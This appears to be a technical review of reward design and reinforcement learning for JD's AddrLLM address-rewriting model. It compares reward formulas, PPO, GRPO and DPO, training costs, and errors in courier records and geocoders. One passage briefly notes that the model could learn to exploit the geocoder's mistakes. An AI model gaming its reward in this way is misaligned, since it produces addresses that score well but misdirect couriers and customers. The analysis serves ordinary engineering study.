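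Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give the unchanged address 0, the correct rewrite 0.77 and the neighbouring street 0.48. JD's shopping site uses a reward closer to this for search queries. Dai and colleagues multiply a relevance score by a score for newly found products, and add credit for retrieving products that shoppers clicked. They then multiply the result by two factors. One depends on how much the wording differs from the original query, and the other shrinks as the rewrite gets longer, to discourage padding.

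AddrLLM rewards a rewrite for staying close to the original, whereas the search system rewards it for being different. Both choices make sense, because most addresses need no change, while a search rewrite that repeats the query finds nothing new. The disadvantage of multiplying the reward terms is that any rewrite the geocoder can't place would score zero, however close its wording is to the original.

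### ReaGeo: predicting the location directly

A developer can also skip the rewritten address and train a model to output a location. *ReaGeo* (2026) does this with geohashes, short codes that stand for cells on the map. Each additional character selects a smaller cell inside the previous one, and nine characters narrow the location to about 2.4 m. The model has 3 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as AddrLLM's. It first learns from pairs of descriptions and geohashes in Beijing, which come from the search logs and place database of the map service Amap. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

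R = (√100 − √D) / 1000

where D is the distance in metres between the predicted and true locations. A perfect prediction earns 0.01, an error of 100 m earns 0, and an error of 400 m earns −0.01. Because of the square root, an improvement from 100 m to 0 is worth as much as one from 400 m to 100 m. AddrLLM's distance score is flat over those last 100 metres. ReaGeo needs the extra precision for descriptions such as "50 meters north of No. 385", which people use when they report accidents. For choosing a delivery station, it would be wasted effort.

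ReaGeo's training method cancels the two constants in the formula. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for each input, here eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes the √100 and the division removes the 1,000, leaving only the differences in √D.

The lack of a lower limit matters more. For example, four of the eight predictions might be 60 m off, three 400 m off and one in Nanjing, 900 km away. Without the Nanjing prediction, the 60 m and 400 m groups would be 2 standard deviations apart. With it, they are only 0.04 apart, so the model would learn to avoid Nanjing but almost nothing about the street. This is less of a problem for a model that covers one city, but a nationwide version would probably need a limit. AddrLLM sets one at 1,000 m.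 *Reasoning Over Space* (2026), which recommends places to visit, uses the logarithm of the distance and caps the penalty, so small errors still affect the reward without being swamped by very large ones.

Adding reinforcement learning raised the share of ReaGeo's predictions within 100 m of the target from 40.6 to 51.3 per cent, and the share within 500 m from 86.1 to 90.9 per cent. Part of the gain may come from the training data rather than the reward. The earlier stage had concentrated on ordinary addresses, while the reinforcement learning stage mainly used relative descriptions like the one above, and such descriptions made up half of the test.

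ReaGeo placed 81.9 per cent of ordinary urban addresses within 100 m of their true locations, compared with 69.9 per cent for Tencent Maps and 66.4 per cent for Baidu Maps. This comparison somewhat favours ReaGeo because the true locations come from Amap's data and the training set covers the surroundings of every test location.

This design appeals to logistics companies because it is simple. Scoring a prediction takes only a distance calculation, so training does not have to wait for a geocoder, and the geocoder's mistakes do not affect the reward. The design also needs no text scores to guard against distortion, because it produces no rewritten text.

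AddrLLM has other advantages. A person can read its output and see which part of the address changed, which is hard with a nine-character code. JD can also add a new housing estate to its database, while ReaGeo has to store the geography in its parameters. *ReaGeo* tests one city at a time and notes that covering a larger area would require a larger model. This is a serious limitation for JD, which delivers across the whole country.

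### Rewarding only the right station

The simplest reward for dispatch would be 1 if the rewrite geocodes into the area of the station that delivered the parcel and 0 otherwise. JD could have computed this, since Yang and colleagues measure station accuracy in their tests. It needs no weights or distance thresholds and matches the dispatch decision exactly. The neighbouring street in the example would score 1 or 0 depending on whether it is in that station's area, whereas the published distance score is 0.7 either way.

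The drawback is that a pass-or-fail reward cannot rank two failures. If all eight outputs in a GRPO group miss the station, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that address. The same happens if all eight succeed. When each output has probability p of success, the chance that the group contains both results is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is only 15 per cent when p is 2 per cent. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows the effect on puzzles where only complete success is rewarded. In mazes, training raised the model's success rate from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent. In FlowFree, a puzzle about connecting matching dots, the rate rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent after 1,000 training steps.

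AddrLLM would start somewhere between the two. Without alignment it repairs 21.8 per cent of abnormal addresses, and if every address had the same chance of repair, 86 per cent of groups would contain both successes and failures. In practice the chances must vary, with the model nearly always repairing some addresses and never repairing others. AddrLLM's training algorithm does not compare outputs in groups, but it also gets no direction from an address whose rewrites always score zero. A station-only reward would therefore probably work for many addresses and fail on the hardest ones.

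When every rewrite fails, a graded reward helps only if the failures differ in score. AddrLLM's distance score is zero for everything beyond a kilometre, so if every rewrite of a nested address lands in Nanjing, only the text scores can separate them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues similarly for blending scores when training a model to rewrite search questions. Even if no rewrite retrieves the answer, one may contain the key name and deserve a higher reward than the rest.

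### Evidence for grading by distance

Experiments on locating things mostly favour graded rewards. *GeoVista* (2025) trained a model to identify where photographs came from, with a reward of 1 for the right country, 2 for the right state or province and 4 for the right city. This version had a median error of 2.35 km, compared with 4.11 km for one rewarded only for the right city, and it named the right city more often in all three kinds of image.

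Hitting a station's area is most like clicking on a button, because any point inside the target will do. In *GUI-G²*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find items on a screen from a written instruction. With a hit-or-miss reward, it found 87.4 per cent of them, slightly below the 88.8 per cent they list for the model before this training. Accuracy was 88.4 per cent when the reward was graded inside the target but zero outside it, and 93.3 per cent when the grading continued outside. Most of the improvement over the hit-or-miss reward therefore came from rewarding near misses more than distant ones.

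*UI-AGILE* (2025) uses the reward shape that had little effect in that comparison, which is zero outside the target and graded inside it. The paper chose this shape because a hit-or-miss reward treats a click on the edge of a button the same as one in the centre, but that difference doesn't matter to a parcel dispatcher.

When Tang and colleagues changed the relative weights of the two terms in their reward, performance fell by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. It fell by 5.5 points when they used the same tolerance for small and large targets. AddrLLM uses thresholds of 100 m and 1,000 m everywhere, although a station in a dense city presumably serves a much smaller area than one in the countryside. If the same holds for AddrLLM, JD would gain more from scaling the thresholds to each station's area than from adjusting the weights.

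A graded reward may need only a few levels. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) trained agents on multi-step tasks and found that a pass-or-fail reward lowered the average score from 0.522 to 0.484, while a graded reward raised it to 0.563. A version with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) reached 0.560. For parcels, the middle level could go to a rewritten address that falls in a neighbouring station's area.

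### When partial credit backfires

Graded rewards do not always produce a better model than all-or-nothing rewards. In *Physics-R1*, Shan Yang (2026) trained a model on olympiad physics problems and compared a reward for correct answers with one that added partial credit. The model rewarded only for correct answers scored 4.9 to 8.9 percentage points higher on three of four sets of open-ended questions, and about the same on the fourth. The comparison used one training run per reward. The partial credit was for things like correct formatting and consistent units, which a model can get right while getting the physics wrong. In programming, *Beyond Binary* (2026) found that rewarding the share of tests a program passes can produce a worse model than rewarding only programs that pass them all.

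Shan Yang points out that under a group-based algorithm, partial credit matters only when it changes the order of the outputs, and that most of these changes occur among wrong answers. Its value therefore depends largely on whether a higher-scoring wrong answer is closer to a right one. Within about a kilometre of the handover, a rewrite that lands nearer is usually closer to the right answer. This is doubtful at longer range, because two streets with the same name can be in cities hundreds of kilometres apart, and choosing the nearer city is no sign of progress, which is a reason to keep AddrLLM's cut-off.

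The text scores are more like the credit for formatting. A rewrite can closely resemble the original and still contain the error that misdirected the parcel, as the unchanged nested address does. The scores' low weights limit the harm.

JD could also combine a station check with distance. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) does something similar for photographs. A guess in the wrong country earns nothing, a guess in the right country earns more the closer it is, and the right city adds a fixed bonus. For parcels, the station check and AddrLLM's distance score could each supply half the reward. The correct rewrite in the example would then earn 1, assuming it lands in the right station's area. The neighbouring street would earn 0.85 inside that area and 0.35 outside it, and the unchanged address would earn 0. Near misses would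 still be ranked by distance, but the reward would drop sharply across the boundary that decides which truck takes the parcel. JD would still need a text score to protect details such as the eastern door.

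## Training the model on that reward

JD first fine-tuned the model on 60 million examples with known answers, 20 million for each of three tasks. It then trained the model on the reward.

| Task | Input | Correct output | Source of the output | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | An address | Its parts, sorted by level | JD's location service | 109 |
| Missing regions | An address with a region deleted | The deleted region | The original delivery order | 71 |
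| Rewriting | A customer's address | A corrected address, or the same one | The location service (15 million) and customers' choices (5 million) | 77 |

Yang and colleagues mixed the three sets and went through them once. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the correct output. A token that the model already considers 90 per cent likely adds 0.11 to the loss, and one it considers 10 per cent likely adds 2.3, so training mostly corrects the model where it is wrong. (The published formula has the sign reversed, surely a misprint, since it would train the model to avoid correct answers.)

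In the many rewriting examples that need no change, the model lowers its loss only by copying the address exactly.

### Why fine-tuning is not enough

JD's location service supplied 35 million of the 60 million outputs. The model learns the service's spelling corrections, but it also learns some of the service's mistakes, because an output is treated as correct even if the service missed an alias and left it in.

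The 5 million examples from customers could in principle teach the model more, because a customer knows where the parcel should go. But some customers had typed only a few keywords before accepting a recommended address. To exclude these records, Yang and colleagues kept a record only if JD's geocoder returned a location for the original text. This filter also removed complete addresses that the geocoder could not place. Addresses that it placed wrongly could remain, and these may be the most useful rewriting examples in the set.

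The limit is not absolute, since AddrLLM without the alignment step still repaired about a fifth of the test addresses that JD's system had misrouted, perhaps helped by retrieval and by the practice with missing regions. But it also damaged some good addresses, and overall it sent slightly fewer addresses to the right station than the existing system did alone.

### One reinforcement learning step

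AddrLLM's alignment step uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model can gain from changing its behaviour in one update.

The model is again rewriting the nested version of JD's head-office address, in English word order, and has copied everything up to "Beijing". It can end the address there or go on to copy "Xuanwu District, Nanjing", which counts as a single choice here for simplicity. The numbers below are invented, and the two rewards come from the earlier example.

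| | Ends after "Beijing" | Copies "Nanjing" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the starting model | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Probability now | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Reward | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| KL penalty | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Reward predicted beforehand | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Advantage | 0.44 | −0.14 |
| Probability where clipping begins | 0.30 | 0.60 |

1. The model writes a rewrite token by token. It draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so it sometimes tries an unlikely one. Here it ends the address after "Beijing".

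2. JD's software geocodes the finished address and computes the reward, 0.95. Half-written addresses get no score.

3. The training program subtracts the KL penalty. A common way to estimate the divergence is to take the logarithm of each token's current probability divided by its probability in the starting model, and add these up. Ending the address has become more likely, so the estimate is log(0.25/0.20) = 0.22. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.02 and the reward falls to 0.93. The estimate for a single output can be negative, as in the other column, but the average over all outputs cannot.

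4. The program calculates the advantage, which measures how much better the result was than expected. The expectation comes from a value network, a second model that predicts the final reward from the text so far. If V(sₜ) is its prediction before token t and Rₜ is any reward that arrives with that token, then

   δₜ = Rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

   Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Nothing follows the last token, so its advantage is 0.93 − 0.49 = 0.44. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the credit for earlier tokens. If λ is 0.95 and the prediction stayed at 0.49 throughout, a token 20 places earlier has an advantage of 0.16.

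5. The program changes the model's parameters to increase

   min(k × A, clip(k, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here k is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and clip keeps k between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the expression rises until the probability of ending the address reaches 0.30 and then stays flat, so one lucky rewrite has only a limited effect. If the model had copied "Nanjing" instead, the negative advantage would push the probability of copying it down until it reached 0.60.

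6. The program also trains the value network to predict the result more accurately. The model then writes new addresses, and the cycle repeats.

The value network starts as a copy of the language model. PPO therefore needs three models of about 7 billion parameters each: the language model being trained, the value network, and the unchanged starting model used to compute the KL penalty.

Yang and colleagues do not publish λ, ε or the KL weight β, and β matters most. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives a known result for this kind of objective. The ideal model's probabilities are the starting probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to add up to 1. In the invented example, with β = 0.1, the probability of ending after "Beijing" would eventually rise from 20 to 99 per cent. With β = 1, it would stop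 at about 32 per cent, and the model would still send most such parcels to Nanjing.

### Time and hardware

The published speed and duration of the alignment step are consistent. At 13 examples a second, four passes through the 4 million delivery records should take

4,000,000 × 4 / 13 ≈ 1,230,000 seconds ≈ 342 hours

which matches the reported 344 hours. Fine-tuning and alignment together took 25 days on a cluster with ten Nvidia H800 GPUs and 160 CPU cores. If all ten GPUs ran throughout, that is about 6,000 GPU-hours, or $18,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Training the retrieval component would add to this, but the total would probably still be small next to the $2 million a year that re-routing costs.

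Fine-tuning on rewrites ran at 72 examples a second, more than five times as fast as alignment. Part of the difference is inherent to reinforcement learning, because the model must generate its output one token at a time and PPO also has to update the value network. In fine-tuning, the correct output is known in advance, so the model can process all its tokens at once.

Yang and colleagues say the main cause is the traffic between the GPUs and the CPUs that calculate the reward, which they found hard to run in parallel. Their test speed supports this explanation, because the same cluster apparently rewrote and geocoded 350 test addresses a second, so neither step seems slow in itself. The GPUs were probably idle for much of the time while the CPUs calculated rewards.

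JD could have saved some of this work by computing the lists of numbers for the customer's address and the delivery-point address only once, since they are the same in all four passes. If the model returns an address unchanged, its location is also the same every time.

### Finding nearby addresses

The model's prompt includes the ten retrieved addresses during alignment and in use, but not during fine-tuning. The model therefore first trains with retrieved addresses during alignment, and some of the benefit that Yang and colleagues attribute to the reward may come from training with those addresses.

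The retriever is a BERT model that started from the text encoder of G2PTL, an earlier model trained on logistics addresses. To teach it geography, Yang and colleagues added a few layers that turn its list of numbers for an address into a longitude and latitude. They trained only these new layers in the first of four passes through the training data, because the layers started with random values and their early errors could have disrupted what BERT had already learned. They trained the whole model in the other three passes. The search uses only BERT's list of numbers, not the predicted coordinates.

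With retrieval, JD does not have to retrain the language model when the address database changes. But the retriever also relies on learned geography, so it would probably need retraining after enough new construction.

Yang and colleagues checked the retriever on addresses from 12 delivery stations in Beijing and found that it separated the stations better than G2PTL. Across 50,000 pairs of Beijing addresses, the difference between the numbers grew roughly with the distance on the ground. They give no separate results for faulty addresses, which are harder. For an address that names both Beijing and Nanjing, the retriever might return neighbours from the wrong city, which could reinforce the error.

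### What a team could use instead of PPO

Developers now have several simpler ways to train on the same reward.

| Method | Rewrites per address | Networks besides the model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | One is enough | Value network, starting model | Each rewrite with a prediction |
| GRPO | Several | Starting model, if there is a KL penalty | Each rewrite with the group's average |
| Fine-tuning on the best samples | Several | None | None, because the rest are discarded |
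| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Two or more | Starting model | A better rewrite with a worse one |

GRPO, the method behind ReaGeo, replaces PPO's value network with the average reward of several outputs. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to train a model to write faster programs, with rewards from running them on real machines. The paper notes that the value network is typically about as large as the language model, so leaving it out saves a lot of memory. Dai and colleagues chose GRPO for JD's shopping search because one query can have several valid rewrites. That reason is weaker for addresses, which usually have one correct form.

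Whether GRPO also learns better than PPO depends on the task. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared the two at many batch sizes (the number of outputs per update). GRPO did better at batch sizes of 16 and above on the simplest version of a simulated running task, but it never overtook PPO on the most complex version. Address rewriting is probably closer to the simplest version, because an address is short and gets one score at the end.

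GRPO's disadvantage for JD is the number of rewards it needs. At 13 rewards a second, scoring eight rewrites for each of the 4 million records would take 684 hours for a single pass. Many groups would also be useless, because the model would return a good address unchanged all eight times.

Fine-tuning on the best samples is much simpler than GRPO or PPO. The model writes several rewrites of each address, software keeps the ones with high rewards, and the model is then fine-tuned on those in the ordinary way. JD could score all the rewrites in bulk before fine-tuning, so the GPUs would not have to wait for rewards. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found this approach competitive with GRPO and PPO. It attributes GRPO's main advantage to skipping problems where every answer is wrong.

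Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, got a less favourable result for fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, using counting problems and a model of 4 billion parameters. The untrained model solved 67.3 per cent of the test problems. Fine-tuning on its correct answers to a mixed set of problems raised this to 69.6 per cent, while GRPO on the same problems raised it to 78.8 per cent. Chaudhry had collected the answers only once, from the untrained model. On a narrower set of problems, where GRPO led by 10.9 points, collecting new answers from the improved model in three rounds reduced that lead by 3.2 points.

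The mix of examples may explain part of the gap. Hard problems made up a third of Chaudhry's mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. Parcels would produce a similar imbalance, since easy addresses would yield many good rewrites and nested ones very few. Chaudhry suggests limiting the number of answers per problem but did not test this. Such a limit would be easy to apply to addresses.

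DPO learns from pairs, and the reward can supply them without human judges. The model writes several rewrites, and the one with the highest reward becomes the preferred output y⁺ and the one with the lowest the rejected output y⁻. Training then minimises

−log σ(β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)])

where p₀ is the starting model and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the change in an output's probability in place of its score. Taobao's alignment step, which learned from ranked search rewrites, is based on a similar idea.

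*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how often the model has to write new outputs during training. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.4 per cent on 500 mathematics problems before training, and 53.7 per cent after DPO on pairs written entirely by that untrained version. When the model wrote new outputs at every update, it reached 58.7 per cent with DPO and 58.1 per cent with GRPO. DPO did just as well (58.9 per cent) when the copy of the model that wrote the outputs was refreshed only every 100 updates. On general instructions, refreshing the copy every few updates also worked about as well as refreshing it every time.

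In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's plans led to success in 21 per cent of tasks with DPO and 18 per cent with GRPO. The paper's explanation is that choosing between plans is naturally a pairwise comparison.

But preference pairs don't record how much better one rewrite is than the other. A rewrite that scores 0.01 higher because it landed a few metres closer counts as much as one that corrects the destination from Nanjing to Beijing. A developer using DPO can drop pairs with nearly equal rewards. GRPO has a similar problem when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

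Given JD's bottleneck, DPO with occasional refreshes looks like the best first choice. The CPUs could score one large batch while the GPUs trained on the previous one, and the model would still learn from its recent mistakes. This recommendation is a guess, because the comparisons covered mathematics and general instructions, not addresses.

### Would a current model need this training?

AddrLLM's two base models, Baichuan-7B and Qwen-7B, date from 2023. Newer models contain far more knowledge, and some address tasks may no longer require fine-tuning.

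Parsing is probably one of them. Tarannum, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *A System for Name and Address Parsing with Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 written instructions and two examples, then checked its output with fixed rules. They report that 99.8 per cent of records were entirely correct. That figure is slightly overstated, since unit numbers were correct in only 99.3 per cent of records, but the accuracy is clearly high. An older pattern-based program had scored 99.34 per cent, so the test was also easy. The 1,500 records were mostly American or synthetic.

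Locating a place remains harder. *ReaGeo* tests Qwen3-Max, a large general-purpose model from 2025, on addresses in urban Beijing. Without extra training, Qwen3-Max placed none of them within 100 m and 25.4 per cent within 500 m. ReaGeo's trained model placed 81.9 per cent within 100 m and 97.2 per cent within 500 m. The sample for Qwen3-Max was probably small, because every percentage reported for it is a multiple of 1/59, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

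Qwen3-Max had to produce the location from memory, while a rewriter can leave that to the geocoder. Many repairs need only general knowledge. Gaere and von Wangenheim corrected twenty addresses by hand for which Nominatim had returned nothing, and all twenty then worked. Typical problems included suite numbers and repeated city names. They did not test a language model, but a current one could probably fix most of these from instructions alone. It might also recognise that an address naming both Beijing and Nanjing contains a mistake. Local aliases such as "JDH" are harder, but retrieved addresses could supply the full name.

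A company that can reach a model only through a provider's interface may be unable to train it with PPO. Cohen and colleagues work around this by learning a fixed adjustment to each token's score, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Their method improved results in mathematics and reasoning, but it is a poor fit for addresses because an adjustment that made "Nanjing" less likely in nested addresses would also make it less likely in addresses that really are in Nanjing.

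AddrLLM does not test a current model with the same instructions and ten retrieved addresses but no further training. Baichuan-7B repaired only 14.9 per cent of abnormal addresses under those conditions. JD could easily run this test, since it already has the delivery coordinates and the software that scores the rewrites.

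## Checking whether the feedback is free of bias

Yang and colleagues call their alignment step "bias-free" because no annotator or trained reward model judges the rewrites. "Bias" can mean three things here, and whether the label is accurate depends on which one is meant.

- Annotators have leanings. They may prefer a longer or more official-looking address, for example.
- A measurement can be wrong in the same direction again and again. Statisticians call this bias, and unlike random error it doesn't shrink as the company collects more records.
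- A system can serve some places or people worse than others. The model might repair most addresses in Shanghai but few in mountain villages.

AddrLLM's design avoids annotator bias, but Yang and colleagues do not test for systematic error or unequal service. They do not check the reward against hand-verified addresses, and their offline results are nationwide totals with no breakdown by region or type of error. They leave testing each type of error to future work.

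Systematic error and unequal service can occur separately. If all couriers' devices reported positions 30 metres too far north, the error would be systematic but would affect everyone equally. Villages could get poor service even with a perfectly accurate reward if the model had few village records to learn from.

### Which errors change what the model learns

The reward for a rewrite y of an address x can be split into three parts:

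r(x, y) = v(x, y) + b(x) + e(x, y)

Here v is the rewrite's real value to JD, b is an error that affects every rewrite of the address equally, and e is an error that differs between rewrites.

The shared error b does little harm in training. In the formula for the ideal model, it multiplies the probability of every rewrite by exp(b/β), and this factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. PPO also roughly cancels b, because the value network learns to predict it and the advantage subtracts that prediction. But b matters if JD compares average rewards between regions, since one region may score lower only because its b is lower.

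The error e can make a worse rewrite score higher than a better one.

### Deliveries that leave no position

AddrLLM trains only on successful deliveries, because only those have a handover position. Padilla (2026), in *Wrong yet Confident*, describes the same limitation in 32,019 records from a food aid programme that delivered to homes in Bayamón, Puerto Rico, in 2020. Every location in the data was reachable, so the records cannot be used to measure how often deliveries fail. The operator had also removed positions that failed its own checks.

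Even a correct record shows where the handover happened, which may differ from the address. The 32,019 deliveries in Bayamón produced only 24,501 different positions, although the programme visited no household twice. Some households shared a building or an access point, and some people collected their food at the vehicle. For AddrLLM, if a courier hands over a parcel at the gate of a large estate, the gate becomes the target. That rarely matters for choosing a station, but it can lower the score of a correct address deep inside the estate.

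Failed deliveries can be common. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (Arora, Choudhary and Kireyev, 2026) uses data from a large Indian delivery company whose couriers received an average of 63 parcels a day and delivered 39. The company tries again on later days and returns a parcel to the merchant after three failed attempts. If faulty addresses are more likely to end in a return, which seems plausible, a training set built on successful deliveries will lack the hardest ones. Sales records have a related problem, because salespeople's effort partly determines which leads become customers.

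JD's misrouted parcels are a partial exception, because many of them are delivered in the end and so leave a position.

### False records from couriers

Arora and colleagues mainly study false explanations for failed deliveries. For instance, a courier who never went to an address might record that the customer was out. The company uses an algorithm to flag such explanations, based on the log of calls to the customer and where the courier was when they entered the explanation. The company does not tell couriers the algorithm's rules, so that they cannot work around them.

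The study covers 852 couriers in nine cities from June to November 2019, and 98.3 per cent of them entered at least one false remark. Arora and colleagues report that 1.77 per cent of parcels had false remarks, but they do not explain why their daily averages, 2.7 false remarks among 63 parcels, give 4.3 per cent.

Each additional false remark reduced a courier's successful deliveries the next day by 0.625 (1.60 per cent of the average) and successful first attempts by 0.682 (1.86 per cent). Arora and colleagues attribute this to couriers trying to hide the false remark by giving that parcel priority the next day, which leaves less time for new parcels.

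These estimates are less certain than they look. A simple regression showed no effect, possibly because couriers enter false remarks for parcels they expect to deliver easily the next day. Arora and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes how many false remarks a courier enters but does not affect the courier's deliveries in any other way. Their instrument was the false remarks entered by other couriers at the same centre over the previous week. Couriers entered fewer when the others had entered more, perhaps because they expected closer checks. But if those checks also changed how couriers worked in other ways, the estimate would be biased. The analysis adjusts for each centre and week, which reduces this problem but does not rule it out.

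False remarks about failures could affect which addresses are in AddrLLM's training data, though they would not put wrong positions into it. Arora and colleagues found more false remarks where the work was more complex, so deliveries to complicated addresses may succeed less often or later.

A false record of a successful delivery does more damage because it includes a location. *Lynchburg Main Post Office, Lynchburg, VA* (2026), an audit by the US Postal Service's Office of Inspector General, found 282 parcels that employees had wrongly scanned inside the post office over three months. They had scanned 149 of these (52.8 per cent) as "Delivered".

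Suppose the nested version of JD's head-office address came with a false record like this, made at a depot 3 km away. The correct rewrite and the unchanged address would both get a distance score of zero. If both had a similarity score of 0.70 with the depot's address, the unchanged address would get a reward of 0.34 and the correct rewrite 0.32, which slightly favours keeping the mistake.

A few false records scattered at random would hardly matter. When the record is true, the correct rewrite leads by 0.61, so if 5 per cent of the records were false, its average lead would still be about 0.58. But if most of the records were false for one kind of address, such as remote houses that couriers would rather not visit, the model could learn not to correct errors in those addresses.

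False scans also occur outside Lynchburg. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Field Operations Service Review* (2025) counted about 1.1 million delivery-status scans that carriers made at their own depots across the United States in February 2025. These include failed attempts as well as deliveries, and the audit doesn't give the total number of scans, so a rate can't be calculated. Postal managers disputed the finding and pointed to their training and monitoring.

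Neither Arora and colleagues nor Padilla examined JD's data, and the postal audits cover only the United States. The studies show how records can be wrong, but their error rates do not apply to JD.

JD filters the positions its couriers report, which suggests that some are wrong. *GenHAR* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses the motion sensors in couriers' handheld devices to recognise walking, standing still and climbing stairs. JD combines the results with GPS tracks to judge whether a reported position is reliable. For example, it can discard a position if the courier was driving throughout the five minutes around the report. After this kind of filtering, JD inferred the locations of 6.8 million addresses, and 93.3 per cent of a test set of 1,000 were correct to within 100 metres. *GenHAR* gives no figure for unfiltered positions. Yang and colleagues do not mention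 filtering AddrLLM's 4 million records in this way.

### Errors in the geocoder

A correct rewrite scores badly if JD's geocoder misplaces it. The low score still makes sense for dispatch, because JD dispatches with the same geocoder and would send the parcel to the wrong place. The reward correctly predicts what the dispatch software will do, even when it is wrong about whether the address is correct.

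The rewritten address still has to be right for the courier, and a model can learn to exploit the geocoder's mistakes. JD might also replace its geocoder, and rewrites that suited the old one's errors could then fail.

JD's existing system placed 90.0 per cent of AddrLLM's test addresses in the right station's area, but only 88.3 per cent within 300 metres of the handover. At least 1.7 per cent were therefore in the right area but more than 300 metres away, which gives them a distance score below 0.8 even though dispatch would have worked. We cannot tell from these figures whether the geocoder or the courier's position was wrong.

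Padilla's round-trip test looks for geocoder errors without anyone having to check addresses by hand:

1. Take a position where someone made a successful delivery.
2. Use the geocoder's reverse function to find the address there.
3. Enter that address in the same geocoder to get a position.
4. Measure the distance between the two positions.

If the distance is large, at least one of the two lookups went wrong. Padilla ran the test on the 24,501 positions from Bayamón with Google, the commercial service HERE and Nominatim. A "civic address" means a street-level address, rather than only a road or no result.

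| | Google | HERE | Nominatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with a civic address | 13,221 | 19,727 | 18,719 |
| Median round-trip distance | 49.2 m | 13.6 m | 12.2 m |
| Within 50 m | 50.6% | 91.2% | 95.3% |
| More than 2 km away | 10.0% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| Largest distance | 56 km | 107 km | 2.3 km |

The percentages refer to the positions for which each geocoder found a civic address. Google's 10.0 per cent is 1,322 positions, or 5.4 per cent of the full set. None of these results came with an error message. In the 30 worst cases, all more than 10 km off, Google and HERE labelled the result as highest precision.

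Another 2,441 positions, also 10.0 per cent of the full set, had no civic address in any of the three geocoders. They made up 18.4 per cent of rural positions but only 1.4 per cent of urban ones. If JD's reverse geocoder had similar gaps, the part of AddrLLM's reward that compares the rewrite with the address at the handover point would be weakest in rural areas.

The ranking of the geocoders is the opposite of the one in Gaere and von Wangenheim, where Google did best and Nominatim worst. Padilla attributes Nominatim's good results partly to volunteers who mapped Puerto Rico after Hurricane María in 2017. Google applied mainland street numbering to housing developments that identify homes by lot codes. A geocoder's accuracy in one region is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

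The wording of an address also affects how often a geocoder places it correctly. In one of Gaere and von Wangenheim's test sets, Nominatim placed 64.4 per cent of addresses in the right map cell when their wording was close to the standard form, and 38.9 per cent when it was not. Google's figures were 89.8 and 81.4 per cent.

Padilla overstates what the round-trip distance shows by describing it as a measure of correctness. If a geocoder's database had the names of two streets swapped, the reverse lookup would return the wrong name and the forward lookup would lead back to the starting point. The test would show no error, but a customer who typed the right name would be sent to the wrong street. Padilla acknowledges a milder version of this problem, in which Nominatim uses part of a neighbour's address and the distance usually stays below 100 metres.

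The test also uses addresses that the geocoder generated, presumably in a form it handles well. Addresses typed by customers are messier, so the error rate on them could be higher.

### Similarity scores, thresholds and weights

Human judgement also enters AddrLLM's reward through its design. JD chose to weight distance three times as heavily as similarity to the customer's text, and not to penalise errors of up to 100 metres. These choices affect all 16 million or so scores, whereas an annotator's bias affects one label at a time.

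The thresholds can disadvantage rural customers. Padilla found 584 rural cases in which the geocoder placed the address on the highway, between 100 metres and 2 km from the home. If we take the midpoint of each distance band Padilla reports, AddrLLM's formula would give these correct addresses an average distance score of about 0.62, compared with 1 when the home is within 100 metres.

If every rewrite of an address has its score lowered by the same amount, that amount is the shared error b, which has little effect on training. But 116 of the 584 homes were more than 1 km from the highway point. A correct rewrite of one of their addresses would get a distance score of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the distance.

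The two text scores depend on BERT, which may work better for some addresses than others. Dropping one detail may change the similarity much more for a short village address than for a long city address. JD could test this on pairs of addresses that people have confirmed as the same place and on pairs from neighbouring places. If BERT separates the two kinds of pairs well in cities but poorly in villages, the text scores are less reliable for villages.

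### Correcting for uneven records

If a company knows what share of deliveries it records in each kind of place, it can correct for uneven recording by weighting. Suppose 1,000 parcels with faulty addresses go to cities and 1,000 to villages, and the model can repair 50 per cent of the city addresses and 20 per cent of the village addresses. The true average repair rate is 35 per cent. But the company has a usable position for 80 per cent of the city deliveries and only 40 per cent of the village deliveries.

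| | City | Village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Records | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Repaired addresses among them | 400 | 80 | 480 |
| Weight of each record | 1.25 | 2.5 | |
| Weighted records | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Weighted repairs | 500 | 200 | 700 |

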